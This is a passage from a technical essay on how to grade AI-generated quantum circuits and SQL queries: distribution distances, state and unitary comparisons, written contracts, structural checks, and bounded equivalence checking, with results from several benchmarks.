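The next table shows how the four measures treat some simple cases. Slim and colleagues don't state the value of ε or the base of the logarithm, so the KL column uses ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and natural logarithms.

| Target | Generated output | KL divergence | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Hellinger infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 35% and 65% | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.023 |
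| 50% and 50% | 34% and 66% | 0.054 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.026 |
| 99% and 1% | 100% and 0% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.010 |
| 100% and 0% | 99% and 1% | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.010 |
| Two outcomes, 50% each | Two other outcomes, 50% each | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 35/65 split passes and a 34/66 split fails. In a GHZ circuit, replacing the H gate with a 72.5° rotation could produce the 35/65 split. An even split needs 90°, so this is a substantial mistake, and a user who needed a fair coin would notice it. With base-2 logarithms, the 35/65 split would have a divergence of 0.068 and fail.

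The grader would reject the circuit that never produces a 1% outcome, although its total variation distance is only a fifteenth of the 35/65 circuit's. Raising ε to 0.0001 would lower the divergence to about 0.04, and the circuit would pass. In the opposite case, where the generated circuit produces an outcome that the target never does, the circuit passes as long as that outcome makes up no more than 4.8% of its results.

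A circuit that works better than the reference can also fail the comparison. On three qubits, the standard version of Grover's search returns the target item with probability 121/128 after two rounds, and each of the seven other items with probability 1/128. A known variant adjusts the phases so that the search always succeeds. If the standard version is the reference, the variant has a divergence of 0.94, far above the threshold, because it never returns the wrong items. The rejection is reasonable if the task is to write the standard circuit, but not if it is to write a program that finds the item.

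### Why one threshold can't suit every task

Shot noise grows with the number of possible outcomes. For a correct circuit with K equally likely outcomes and N shots, the average KL divergence is roughly (K − 1)/2N, as long as each outcome comes up several times. With 1,024 shots, that is 0.0005 for two outcomes and 0.06 for the 128 outcomes of seven qubits. A threshold of 0.05 would reject most correct seven-qubit circuits of this kind, but would be much looser than necessary for two outcomes. With two outcomes, a threshold of 0.0043 would still pass 99.7% of correct circuits and reject most circuits with a split more uneven than 45/55.

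Rare outcomes add to the problem. In a batch of 100 shots from a correct circuit, an outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, smoothing with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ raises the circuit's divergence to about 0.17, and the circuit fails.

Pooling the tasks can hide such cases. Suppose 20 tasks contribute equally to the pool, and one of them accounts for all the divergences above the 99.7th percentile. Correct circuits would then fail that task up to 6% of the time and almost never fail the others.

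Setting a separate threshold for each task would be an easy improvement, because the calibration runs contain enough information to do it. For small circuits, a simulator can calculate the exact probabilities from the amplitudes, which removes shot noise. Conductor Quantum considers a single KL threshold most brittle when many outcomes each have a small probability. It uses Hellinger fidelity instead, with a tolerance for each task.

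### A wrong sign that no histogram shows

Changing the distance or the threshold doesn't help when two different states have the same output distribution. One example is the four-qubit GHZ chain from the previous section, with a Z gate added at the end. Putting the Z gate straight after the H gate has the same effect, because the CNOTs preserve the minus sign and the final state is still (|0000⟩ − |1111⟩)/√2. Either circuit has the same output distribution as the correct one, so all four measures give a perfect match.

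Applying an H gate to every qubit just before the measurement changes the measurement basis and exposes the mistake. The gates turn |0000⟩ into a sum of all 16 bit strings, each with amplitude 1/4, and |1111⟩ into the same sum, except that strings with an odd number of 1s have amplitude −1/4. In the GHZ state, the two contributions cancel for the odd strings and add up for the even ones, so the result always has an even number of 1s. With the minus sign, the even strings cancel and the result always has an odd number. The two circuits now have no outcomes in common, so the total variation distance is 1.

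Measuring in a second basis doesn't catch every phase error. The states (|0000⟩ + i|1111⟩)/√2 and (|0000⟩ − i|1111⟩)/√2 have the same distribution when measured directly, and after the H gates both give all 16 strings with equal probability. Applying an S gate to one qubit before the H gates makes them distinguishable, because it turns the first state into (|0000⟩ − |1111⟩)/√2 and the second into the GHZ state, (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2.

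A simulator makes these extra measurements unnecessary because it can compare the two states directly, ignoring global phase. Comparing states is the better check whenever a task requires a particular state. Conductor Quantum does this for circuits that encode data in the Shor and Steane error-correcting codes, so a circuit with the right bit strings but the wrong signs fails.

Direct measurement is an even weaker test for tasks that ask for a gate. Measuring immediately after a Z or S gate gives the same outcome probabilities as an empty circuit, whatever the input. A grader that used only direct measurement would therefore accept an empty circuit as a Z gate.

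### Bit strings in the wrong order

A correct output can also look wrong because toolkits order qubits differently. Qiskit writes qubit 0 on the right of the bitstring, while Cirq and PennyLane normally write it on the left. If a three-qubit circuit flips qubits 0 and 1, Qiskit gives 011 and the others give 110. A grader that compares the strings as written gets a total variation distance of 1 and, with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, a KL divergence of 23, although the qubits are in the same state.

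The GHZ state is a poor test for reversed bit order because 0000 and 1111 are the same in both directions. A distribution that changes when its strings are reversed is more useful. Munich Quantum Toolkit's *Structured quantum benchmarks* includes a three-bit example that gives 000 and 100 with equal probability. Reversing the strings turns 100 into 001, which raises the total variation distance from 0 to 0.5. The toolkit records the bit order alongside the reference, so the grader can convert both outputs to the same order before comparing them.

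### Optimisation circuits, where many distributions will do

In quantum optimisation, each bit string represents a possible solution and has a cost. A good circuit makes low-cost solutions likely, but it doesn't have to produce any particular distribution.

Suppose that the task is to put two connected points of a network into different groups. Both 01 and 10 are perfect answers. If the reference always returns 01 and the generated circuit always returns 10, the distributions have nothing in common, yet the circuits are equally good. A more suitable measure is the **expectation value**, the average cost over the circuit's outputs:

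E = Σ Q(x) × cost(x).

Two circuits can have the same expectation value and still differ in a way that matters. Suppose the best solution to a minimization problem has an objective value of 0. One circuit always returns a solution with a value of 1, while another returns the best solution half the time and a solution with a value of 2 the other half. Both have an expectation value of 1, but ten runs of the second circuit have a 99.9% chance of finding the best solution, and the first circuit will never find it.

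Jern, Uotila and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of measure in *Agent-Q*. They trained a small Qwen model on about 14,000 circuits for twelve kinds of problem on networks, then asked it for 200 new circuits, of which 171 were valid code. The median gap between a valid circuit's expectation value and that of the optimised reference was 0.07, compared with 0.85 or more for the other models. The mean gap was 0.53, so a few circuits were much worse.

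The KL divergences look far less impressive, averaging 6.781 against 9.623 for circuits with random parameters. If a reference always returns one bit string, a divergence of 6.781 means the generated circuit returns it about once in 880 runs. Some of the circuits may have favoured other good solutions. Part of the contrast also comes from comparing a median with an average, which a few terrible results can inflate.

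Yu, Uotila and colleagues (2025), in *Quasar*, built these measures into training. Their model earns a reward for each circuit it writes:

1. A circuit that isn't valid code gets −1.
2. A valid circuit gets a higher reward the closer its output distribution is to the reference's, by Jensen–Shannon distance.
3. If the distributions are far apart, the grader also looks at the expectation value, so that a good circuit with an unusual distribution can still earn a reward.
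4. If either result is good enough, a conventional optimiser adjusts the circuit's angles. The reward depends on how few steps it needs and how low the final cost is.

For the final evaluation, Yu and colleagues counted a circuit as successful if its expectation value was within 0.2 of the reference's. Separately, they counted it as high-quality if its KL divergence was at most 0.1. The table gives results for one attempt at each of 580 test cases.

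| Model | Valid code | Expectation value within 0.2 | KL divergence at most 0.1 | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar | 99.3% | 22.4% | 17.2% | 11.6 |
| Same base model, trained only on examples | 97.4% | 19.0% | 15.2% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.8% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 19.9 |

Every model scored better on expectation value than on KL divergence, which fits the argument that different distributions can serve equally well. But the limit of 0.2 has the same weakness as a single KL threshold, because the range of costs differs from problem to problem. An error of 0.2 is large if costs range from 0 to 1 and trivial if they range from 0 to 100.

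The success rates are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. At least half of Agent-Q's valid circuits were within 0.07 of the reference, but the model in the second row, which was trained on the same dataset, got within 0.2 only 19% of the time. The base models and test samples differ, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. Comparing numbers between the two papers would be unwise.

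Yu and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time to see which mattered. Without the distribution reward, the share of circuits within 0.2 fell from 22.4% to 5.2%. Without the expectation-value reward, it fell only to 20.7%. They conclude that quality depends mainly on matching the distribution. But removing the distribution reward also cut the share of valid code to 66.4%, while a model rewarded only for valid code reached 99.1%. That training run probably had a more general problem, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring distributions as a measure of correctness.

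The successor system keeps both measures. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Vista*, chose Jensen–Shannon distance over KL divergence because it has an upper limit and made training more stable, and they state that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. They also print a corrected formula for the expectation-value reward. The Quasar paper gives it as

(E − E_min)/(E_max − E_min),

where E_min and E_max are the lowest and highest possible costs. This is 0 for a perfect circuit and 1 for the worst one, so as a reward it would favour bad circuits. *Vista* subtracts it from 1. The slip may be only in the paper, since Quasar's training did improve its expectation values.

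The uncorrected fraction works well as a measure of error. Quasar's circuits averaged 0.16, even though their average Jensen–Shannon distance from the reference was 0.79. The same circuits with random angles averaged 0.36, and a standard method that uses no language model averaged 0.007. The lowest and highest costs come from the problem itself, so a grader that uses this scale doesn't need a reference circuit.

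## The case for grading against a written contract, and when structure should count

A reference solution is only one example of a right answer. Some of its features are necessary for the task and others are its programmer's choices, and a grader can't tell which are which from the code alone. Supporters of contracts therefore want generated code to be graded against the requirements of the task, all of them written down.

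A written contract is most clearly needed when nobody has found the best answer yet. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models design circuits for eight tasks from fields such as chemistry and number theory. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains that Claude received plain-language specifications and an automated evaluator that checked and scored each design. In seven of the tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. A grader that rewarded similarity to the published circuits would have marked these improvements down.

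The contract must also specify how much error is acceptable. As Gu and colleagues point out, a circuit that is allowed to fail occasionally can leave out parts that are used only for rare inputs. The same circuit can therefore be correct under one contract and wrong under a stricter one.

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes the strictest kind of contract. AI agents must prove that their programs meet specifications written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They must also prove how many resources the programs need to run.

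### How QCircuitEval works

QCircuitEval, a benchmark from the company Conductor Quantum, has a contract for each task that fixes the inputs, the target result, the bit order, the function's signature, the kind of comparison, the tolerance, the limits on computing resources and any required construction. Conductor Quantum derives the target from the task statement and stores a hash of it, a short code that changes whenever the target does. The hash makes later edits detectable, but it doesn't verify that the original target was correct.

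A contract in this style for the four-qubit GHZ task might read:

- Input: four qubits, all starting at 0.
- Output: a circuit without measurements, returned by a function called `ghz`.
- Target: the state (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2.
- Comparison: the final state, ignoring global phase, with an allowance for rounding.
- Construction: ordinary gates only, with no command that loads the amplitudes directly.

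It doesn't mention which qubit controls which CNOT, so the chain and branched circuits both satisfy it.

The grading goes as follows:

1. The grader runs the generated code in its own toolkit, which is Qiskit, Cirq, PennyLane or Nvidia's CUDA-Q.
2. It translates the resulting circuit into a common format, so that the same checks work for all four toolkits.
3. A structural grader inspects the qubits, gates, measurements and source code for the required construction and for banned shortcuts.
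4. A functional grader simulates the circuit and compares its behaviour with the target.

No language model takes part in the grading. A program has to satisfy both graders, and it fails if either finds a mismatch. The grader records an execution error if the result is too close to the tolerance to call or if it can't justify a decision for another reason. Programs that exceed the limits on time, memory or size get a separate label.

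Separating "wrong" from "undecided" helps anyone investigating the failures. But only verified passes count towards the score, so an undecided program lowers it as much as a wrong one. A reader would need the number of undecided programs to know how much of a low score comes from wrong ones.

The benchmark has 58 core tasks and 12 on quantum error correction. Each task is run in four toolkits, so a full run produces 280 programs. The published run from 2026 covers ten models in 33 configurations. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest core score, passing 215 of 232 programs (92.67%). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.6 each passed 211, a difference equal to one task across the four toolkits. Seven configurations scored at least 90%, and Conductor Quantum calls the benchmark saturated. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models.

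The best model has only 17 failures left, so even a few false rejections would make up a noticeable share of them. Conductor Quantum has adversarial tests for the shortcuts it bans, but it does not report how often its graders reject correct programs.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it uses QCircuitEval to develop Coda. According to Conductor Quantum's *Coda*, the product turns a user's description of a problem into a circuit, checks the circuit and runs it on a quantum computer. InfoQ (2026) describes Coda as a layer on top of existing toolkits and hardware. A company that sells generated circuits has good reason to want an accurate grader, but an outside audit would still be useful.

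### Choosing what to compare

The contract's author has to decide which mathematical object represents a correct answer. The right choice depends on what the user will do with the program.

| What the task asks for | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bit strings with particular probabilities | Output distribution | Finding a hidden string |
| A state for later steps to use | State | Preparing a GHZ state |
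| An operation that works on any input | Unitary | Building a CNOT from other gates |
| An operation in which some qubits always start at 0 | Restricted unitary | An oracle with a spare qubit |
| An operation that resets or discards qubits | Channel | Resetting a qubit to 0 |
| An ordinary function with few inputs | Truth table | Adding two 2-bit numbers |

A restricted unitary, or isometry, keeps only the matrix columns for inputs that can occur. The Bernstein–Vazirani oracles with and without a spare qubit match exactly when compared on those columns.

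For full and restricted unitaries, QCircuitEval uses the operator norm of the difference, which avoids process fidelity's averaging problem by taking the largest distance between the two circuits' outputs for any input state. By this measure, the empty Grover oracle that scored 0.996 is about 1.41 away from the correct oracle, even with the most favourable global phase, so any sensible tolerance would reject it.

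A channel can describe an operation that has no unitary. To compute one, a simulator can entangle each input qubit with an extra qubit that the program doesn't act on, run the program, and record the joint state of all the qubits. The resulting Choi matrix determines what the program does to every input. QCircuitEval also has two core tasks in which the grader checks measurement results together with the states that accompany them.

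For truth tables, QCircuitEval runs every input instead of a sample. Two 2-bit numbers have only 16 combinations.

A contract that specifies the wrong object can be as misleading as a bad reference. In 36 of QCircuitEval's 70 tasks, the target is a distribution, which is fine if the user only needs the bit strings. But a single target distribution can be too narrow when a task has many good answers, as optimisation tasks often do. The contract could then state a property instead, such as "returns a best solution at least 90% of the time", just as a property check in ordinary code accepts any valid pair of indices.

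### Four circuits under four checks

For tasks about states, the natural score is the **state overlap**. If the reference state has amplitudes αₓ and the generated state has amplitudes βₓ, then

overlap = |Σ αₓ* βₓ|²,

where * means the complex conjugate and the sum covers all bit strings x. The overlap is 1 if the states match up to global phase and 0 if some measurement can always tell them apart.

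QCircuitEval uses the trace distance, which for pure states is √(1 − overlap). It is the most that the probability of any measurement result can differ between the two states. An overlap of 0.99 therefore allows a difference of up to ten percentage points.

The next table shows how four circuits score against the GHZ chain. The third adds a Z gate to the end of the chain and so gets the sign wrong. The fourth applies an X gate to every qubit, so it produces only 1111, one of the two expected bit strings.

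| Circuit | Text | Distribution | State overlap | Unitary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (the reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Branched | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Chain with the wrong sign | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Writes 1111 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The distribution column gives Hellinger fidelity and the unitary column gives process fidelity. The text score is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of tokens one would have to change, add or remove to turn one program into the other, and n is the length of the longer program in tokens. It counts only the lines that apply gates, which come to 30 tokens for the chain.

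If the task is to prepare the GHZ state, a grader should accept the first two circuits and reject the others. A state overlap check with any strict cut-off does this. The distribution check also accepts the circuit with the wrong sign, and the unitary check also rejects the branched circuit. Those decisions would be right only for other tasks.

A text cut-off of 0.9 would also give the right verdicts here, but only by luck. Changing the chain's first gate from `qc.h(0)` to `qc.h(1)` alters one token, as the branched circuit does, so the changed circuit also scores 0.97 and would pass, even though it prepares the wrong state, (|0000⟩ + |0111⟩)/√2.

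The state check catches another mistake that the distribution check misses. Suppose a program measures qubit 0 right after the H gate and then applies the CNOTs. It still gives four zeros or four ones with equal probability, but each run leaves the qubits in either |0000⟩ or |1111⟩, with no entanglement. Both states have an overlap of 0.5 with the GHZ state.

### Right answers without the work

None of these comparisons checks how the program reached its result. Conductor Quantum gives the example of a supposed adder that returns 0110, the correct answer to the demonstration problem, without storing or adding the two numbers. The functional check accepts the output, but the structural grader rejects the program because it contains no adder.

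If the adder takes its numbers as arguments, trying every pair would also expose the cheat. A more careful cheat could store all 16 answers for 2-bit numbers and pass the whole truth table. QCircuitEval has a check for functions that branch on their arguments like this. But testing the adder on a superposition of inputs would also work, because a Python lookup table can't handle numbers held in qubits, as a quantum adder must. Widening the set of inputs is usually the better remedy, since it can't reject a correct program for having an unusual design.

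Some tasks have no other inputs to try. Seefried and colleagues describe a QuanBench task that asks for Grover's search with 00 as the target. The intended tests compare the output distribution with the reference's and check that 00 is the most common result. On two qubits, one round of Grover's search returns 00 every time, but so does an empty circuit, because the qubits start in that state. The empty circuit would therefore pass both tests. A structural check could require an oracle and the step that amplifies the target, or the task could be rewritten so that the grader supplies an oracle with a hidden target.

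A user may also want a particular algorithm for its own sake, such as a teacher who asks for merge sort. Structure also matters on a real quantum computer, which can make an error at any gate, so two circuits with the same unitary can differ greatly in how often they work. A limit on depth (the number of layers of gates that must run one after another) or on the number of two-qubit gates is therefore a practical requirement.

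A contract can also reasonably require fault tolerance, which means that one faulty gate must not cause more errors than the error-correcting code can repair. Suppose that qubit 2 flips by accident just before the last CNOT of a four-qubit GHZ circuit. In the chain, that CNOT copies the error to qubit 3, but in the star, where qubit 0 controls every CNOT, the error stays on qubit 2. Without faults, the two circuits prepare the same state. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes circuits and a verifier exhaustively checks their fault tolerance. This check is also a test of behaviour, because it covers what a circuit does when faults occur.

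### When a structural rule is unfair

QuanBench has a much cruder structural rule. Guo and colleagues list, among their constraints, that a generated circuit may use only kinds of gates that appear in the reference. The GHZ chain and the circuit built with controlled-Z gates are equivalent, but whichever one is the reference, the rule rejects the other.

The rule doesn't stop shortcuts either. An empty circuit uses no gates, so it can't use a forbidden one, and the fake Grover search would pass.

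Limits on gates make sense for some tasks. Without a limit, a program that has to break a Toffoli gate into simpler gates could return the Toffoli gate itself. When a task needs such a limit, the prompt should list the permitted gates. Guo and colleagues say their prompts cover the problem, the qubits, the algorithm and the measurements. That list doesn't include permitted gates, though individual prompts may name them.

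This suggests that a structural rule is fair only if it is explicit in the prompt or implied by the task. For example, the prompt "Write an adder" rules out returning a stored sum but not using controlled-Z gates.

Minimum gate counts need care under this test. QCircuitEval's contracts can require a minimum number of entangling gates, which helps catch programs that skip the computation. But if a contract for the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm required even one such gate, it would reject the version without a spare qubit, which needs only H and Z gates. Conductor Quantum doesn't say whether its prompts state every construction requirement.

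Requirements that are missing from the prompts can invalidate a benchmark's results. Seefried and colleagues wrote 96 tasks, called QuantumBenchEval, and then audited their checks. In a topic on optimisation, the grader required exact resource figures that the prompts never specified. Removing only those checks raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the same programs from 0% to 94.1%. In a topic on dividing up networks, the grader required a reproducibility score in a form that no prompt explained. Removing that check raised the model's pass rate from 1.2% to 92.9%.

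All the reference solutions in the network topic had passed the hidden check. Running the reference helps find a broken grader, but it can't reveal a requirement that the reference's author knew and the model didn't. Seefried and colleagues recommend disclosing every quantity the grader checks.

### A disputed case from chemistry

Coleman and Marfatia (2026), in *Gatekeepers and Hallucinations*, compared circuits with three reference numbers, and the test does not give the same result for all three. They asked eight models for a circuit to estimate the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. The prompt specified a standard template, UCCSD (unitary coupled cluster with single and double excitations), which represents one or two electrons moving to higher energy levels. A conventional computer then adjusts the circuit's angles to lower the energy.

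The reference circuit has three adjustable parameters, a depth of 73 and 24 CNOTs. The template determines the number of parameters, because for this molecule it has two single excitations and one double excitation. Amazon's Nova Pro reported ten parameters, Qwen 3-32B eight and OpenAI's OSS-120B one. The prompt asked for UCCSD, so it is fair to count these as errors.

Penalizing an answer for using only one parameter would be unfair if the prompt had asked only for the energy, because symmetry makes the single excitations unnecessary in this small model of hydrogen, and one parameter is enough to reach the exact answer. But this doesn't justify OSS-120B's answer, because the prompt asked for a specific template and the answer's other figures were also inconsistent with it.

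Depth and CNOT count are harder to defend as standards of correctness. Coleman and Marfatia say that these values depend on the version of Qiskit, the order of the excitations and how far the software breaks down the circuit. Yet they treat reported depths of 10 or 30 as evidence that some models hadn't produced the requested kind of circuit. A low depth alone doesn't prove that, though their conclusion may well be right for those models.

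CNOT counts vary widely with the construction. A textbook method turns the double excitation alone into eight rotations with six CNOTs each, or 48, twice the reference's 24 for the whole circuit. *New Quantum Circuit Design Reduces Resources Required for Quantum Chemistry Algorithms* (2026), from the German science news service idw, describes a 12-CNOT circuit for a closely related operation. Each single excitation can be done with two more, so a complete circuit might need about 16. A grader that required exactly 24 would reject this more efficient circuit. If the CNOT count matters, the prompt can set a maximum, and circuits that use fewer will still pass.

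The study is weak evidence about how well such numbers identify bad circuits. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a circuit that the researchers confirmed by running it, and that circuit matched all three values. Some of the other figures came from a model's own report, but a grader should count them from the circuit. In two cases, the displayed code didn't come from the model, because the testing platform had failed to extract any code and had silently substituted its own template, filled in with the wrong molecule.

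### Contracts cost work and can be wrong

Writing a check for every task takes time. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) translated 350 of Microsoft's quantum programming exercises into Qiskit, each with its own test of the final state or measurement results. AI agents wrote the first drafts, and the researchers reviewed every task. About 30% needed substantial manual work, mostly those involving measurements, spare qubits or several groups of qubits. These exercises already had tests in Microsoft's language, so writing tests from scratch would probably take longer.

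On current evidence, language models seem too unreliable to judge each program, though using them would take less work. Seefried and colleagues found that a Claude model passed one program and failed another that was identical character for character, though both correctly swapped two qubits with three CNOTs. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* tested thirteen models on 260 pairs of quantum programs, half of them equivalent. The models reliably spotted pairs that weren't equivalent but had much more trouble recognising those that were. A judge with this weakness would tend to reject correct programs for being different, which is the error that contracts are meant to prevent.

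Language models can write the checks instead, but those checks also need to be verified. *QTestBench* (2026) includes two failures from one PennyLane task. One generated test suite never ran the program on the official inputs, so it passed circuits that returned wrong values. Another rejected the correct human solution because two nearly equal numbers differed by slightly more than its tolerance.

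Human authors make similar mistakes. One QuantumBenchEval task is to split four processor cores into two balanced groups with few connections between them. Putting all four in one group cuts no connections and passes every check, although the prompt forbids it. In three other tasks, the data contradict the required answer. Replacing a stored solution with a written definition doesn't remove human error, but it lets reviewers read and dispute the requirements.

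The reference solution is still useful for testing the contract. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The contract's author should also test it on correct programs with different designs, to look for false rejections, and on programs with small mistakes, to look for false acceptances. For the GHZ task, the branched circuit and the circuit with the wrong sign would be good first tests.

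## Whether equivalence can be decided for programs of realistic size

Any finite set of tests can miss a wrong program. An **equivalence checker**, a tool that tries to prove or refute that two programs or circuits behave the same on all inputs, would close that gap wherever there is a trustworthy reference solution. How difficult this is depends on the kind of program. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpotIt* that formal checking is already fast enough to grade database queries, while Merilehto points out that no known general checker for quantum circuits runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

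### Why no checker works for every pair of programs

As Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, put it, no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs and always finish. The reason goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose that M is any program without inputs, and that `has_stopped(M, n)` runs M for n steps and reports whether it has stopped by then:

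```python
def p(n):
    return has_stopped(M, n)

def q(n):
    return False
```

Both functions always finish. If M never stops, p returns False for every n, just like q. If M stops after 5,000 steps, p(5000) is True. So p and q are equivalent exactly when M runs forever, and a checker that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

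It's easier to show that p and q differ than to show that they're equivalent. A checker that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a difference if there is one, but will search forever if there isn't.

Turing's result rules out a single method that decides equivalence for every pair of programs, but people can still settle particular pairs. Some very short pairs are hard. Proving that `a**n + b**n == c**n` always gives the same result as `False`, for positive whole numbers a, b and c and any whole number n above 2, means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians about 350 years.

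The argument about M needs infinitely many possible inputs. Loop-free code on fixed-size numbers and queries on tables with a limited number of rows and fixed-size values have only finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. For quantum circuits, it could compare the unitaries, which are finite matrices.

Even when equivalence is decidable, deciding it can take too long. For ordinary logic circuits, the problem is coNP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. But many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. For example, EquiBench includes a pair of assembly programs that count the 1s in a 64-bit number, one using a loop and the other a single processor instruction. The tool that found the shorter program also proved that the two agree on all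 2⁶⁴ inputs, which are too many to test one by one.

### How a solver looks for a difference

Checkers usually use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for the search. The checker expresses the claim that the two programs give different outputs as a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and the solver either finds values that satisfy them or proves that there are none.

In an example from Klopfenstein and colleagues, one database query lists every id greater than 1 in a table, and another lists every id greater than 2. Suppose that the table has one row, with an unknown id x:

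1. The first query returns the row if x > 1.
2. The second query returns it if x > 2.
3. The outputs differ if exactly one of these conditions holds.
4. No number is above 2 without being above 1, so x must be above 1 and at most 2.

The only such whole number is 2, which the solver returns as a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by running both queries on a table that contains that id.

If the second query selected ids of at least 2 instead, the solver would need a whole number that is either above 1 and below 2, or at most 1 and at least 2, to tell the queries apart. No such number exists, so the queries agree on every one-row table.

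Loops make this harder because the solver needs a fixed set of conditions. A common compromise is to write out the loop body a fixed number of times. The proof then covers only inputs that need no more repetitions than that.

### Two queries that agree until there is a tie

Suppose that a user asks for every employee with the maximum salary, and that the database records a salary for everyone. Here are two attempts:

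```sql
-- Query A
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees);

-- Query B
SELECT name FROM employees
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Query A finds the highest salary and returns everyone who earns it. Query B sorts the employees by salary and takes the first row.

| Employees | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 90 | Ana | Ana |
| Ana 90, Ben 80 | Ana | Ana |
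| Ana 90, Ben 90 | Ana and Ben | Only one of them |

Queries A and B would return the same result on a test database with a thousand employees and a single top earner, but a solver can find a difference using only two rows. If the rows have salaries s and t, query A returns the first row when s ≥ t and the second when t ≥ s, while query B always returns exactly one row. The outputs can differ only if both conditions hold, so the solver sets s equal to t and picks two different names.

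Query B is wrong for this request, but it would be right if the database did not allow two equal salaries. A checker therefore needs the database's rules as well as the queries. *VeriEQL* (2024), an SQL checker, includes these rules in the conditions it gives the solver.

The verdict also depends on how the grader compares results. If both top earners are called Ana, query A returns the name twice and query B returns it once. *UniQL* (2026) explains that graders in the style of BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about databases, turn results into unordered sets, which makes these two results identical. UniQL's own grader counts duplicates and checks row order when the query specifies one.

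### From exact match to bounded verification

Benchmarks such as BIRD and the older Spider test whether a model can turn a question into SQL by comparing its query with a reference query. Spider's official metric was exact set match, which splits both queries into clauses and requires the same set of clauses. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) measured the metric's errors on 21 systems, each of which answered 1,034 Spider questions. Exact set match wrongly rejected 2.6% of a system's answers on average and 8.1% in the worst case. Running both queries on Spider's own databases and comparing the results wrongly accepted 6.5% on average, and 11.0% for the hardest questions.

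Zhong and colleagues measured these errors against a stricter test. For each reference query, they made an average of 94 "neighbours" by changing one detail at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or dropping a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept those on which a neighbour gave a different result from the reference when it had not done so on the others, which left about 42 per query. A generated query passes if it returns the same result as the reference on all of them. They read 100 queries that passed this test but failed exact set match, and found all of them equivalent to the reference.

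Random databases miss some differences. One reference query counts the dogs younger than the average age, and a neighbour query counts the dogs no older than the average. Their results differ only if some dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens in random data. A solver that begins with one-row tables would find the difference immediately, because a single dog is always exactly the average age, so the first query returns 0 and the second returns 1.

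Another case shows how strict "all inputs" can be. Zhong and colleagues count `SELECT MAX(transcript_date)` as equivalent to sorting the dates and taking the first. Ties don't matter here, because the output is the date itself. But on an empty table, the first query returns a row containing NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, and the second returns no rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues set their checker to ignore such counterexamples, which seems sensible, since few users would care.

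Their system, SpotIt, extends VeriEQL to handle more operations on dates and text. For each query that passed on BIRD's test database, it looks for a counterexample with at most one row per table, then two, up to five. This is **bounded verification**, because a proof covers only databases within the limit. SpotIt also runs both queries on each counterexample to confirm that their results differ. The researchers tested ten systems on 1,533 questions. The table gives the percentage of queries that each of the top five systems got right, with its rank among the ten in brackets. For the last column, they also tried the counterexamples found for one system on all the others.

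| System | BIRD's test database | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3 (1) | 58.8 (3) | 57.8 (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5 (2) | 59.8 (1) | 59.1 (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4 (3) | 55.9 (6) | 55.0 (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2 (4) | 59.5 (2) | 59.0 (2) |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.2 (5) | 58.5 (4) | 58.0 (3) |

Across all ten systems, SpotIt lowered measured accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. When it found a counterexample, it took less than four seconds on average. Allowing two rows instead of one exposed many more differences, but allowing more than three added little.

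The lower scores should not be read as the true ones. When the researchers inspected 50 of CSC-SQL 32B's newly rejected queries, the generated query was wrong in only 26% of cases. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong. One reference is meant to select abnormal test results with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the condition excludes '-' but wrongly includes '+-'. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference, yet on BIRD's own data the faulty query and a correct one return the same date of birth.

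If the sample is typical, only about 54 of the 207 queries that CSC-SQL 32B lost were really wrong, which would account for 3.5 points of its 13.5-point fall. The new ranking therefore isn't clearly better than the old one. The counterexamples are still very useful for finding bad references.

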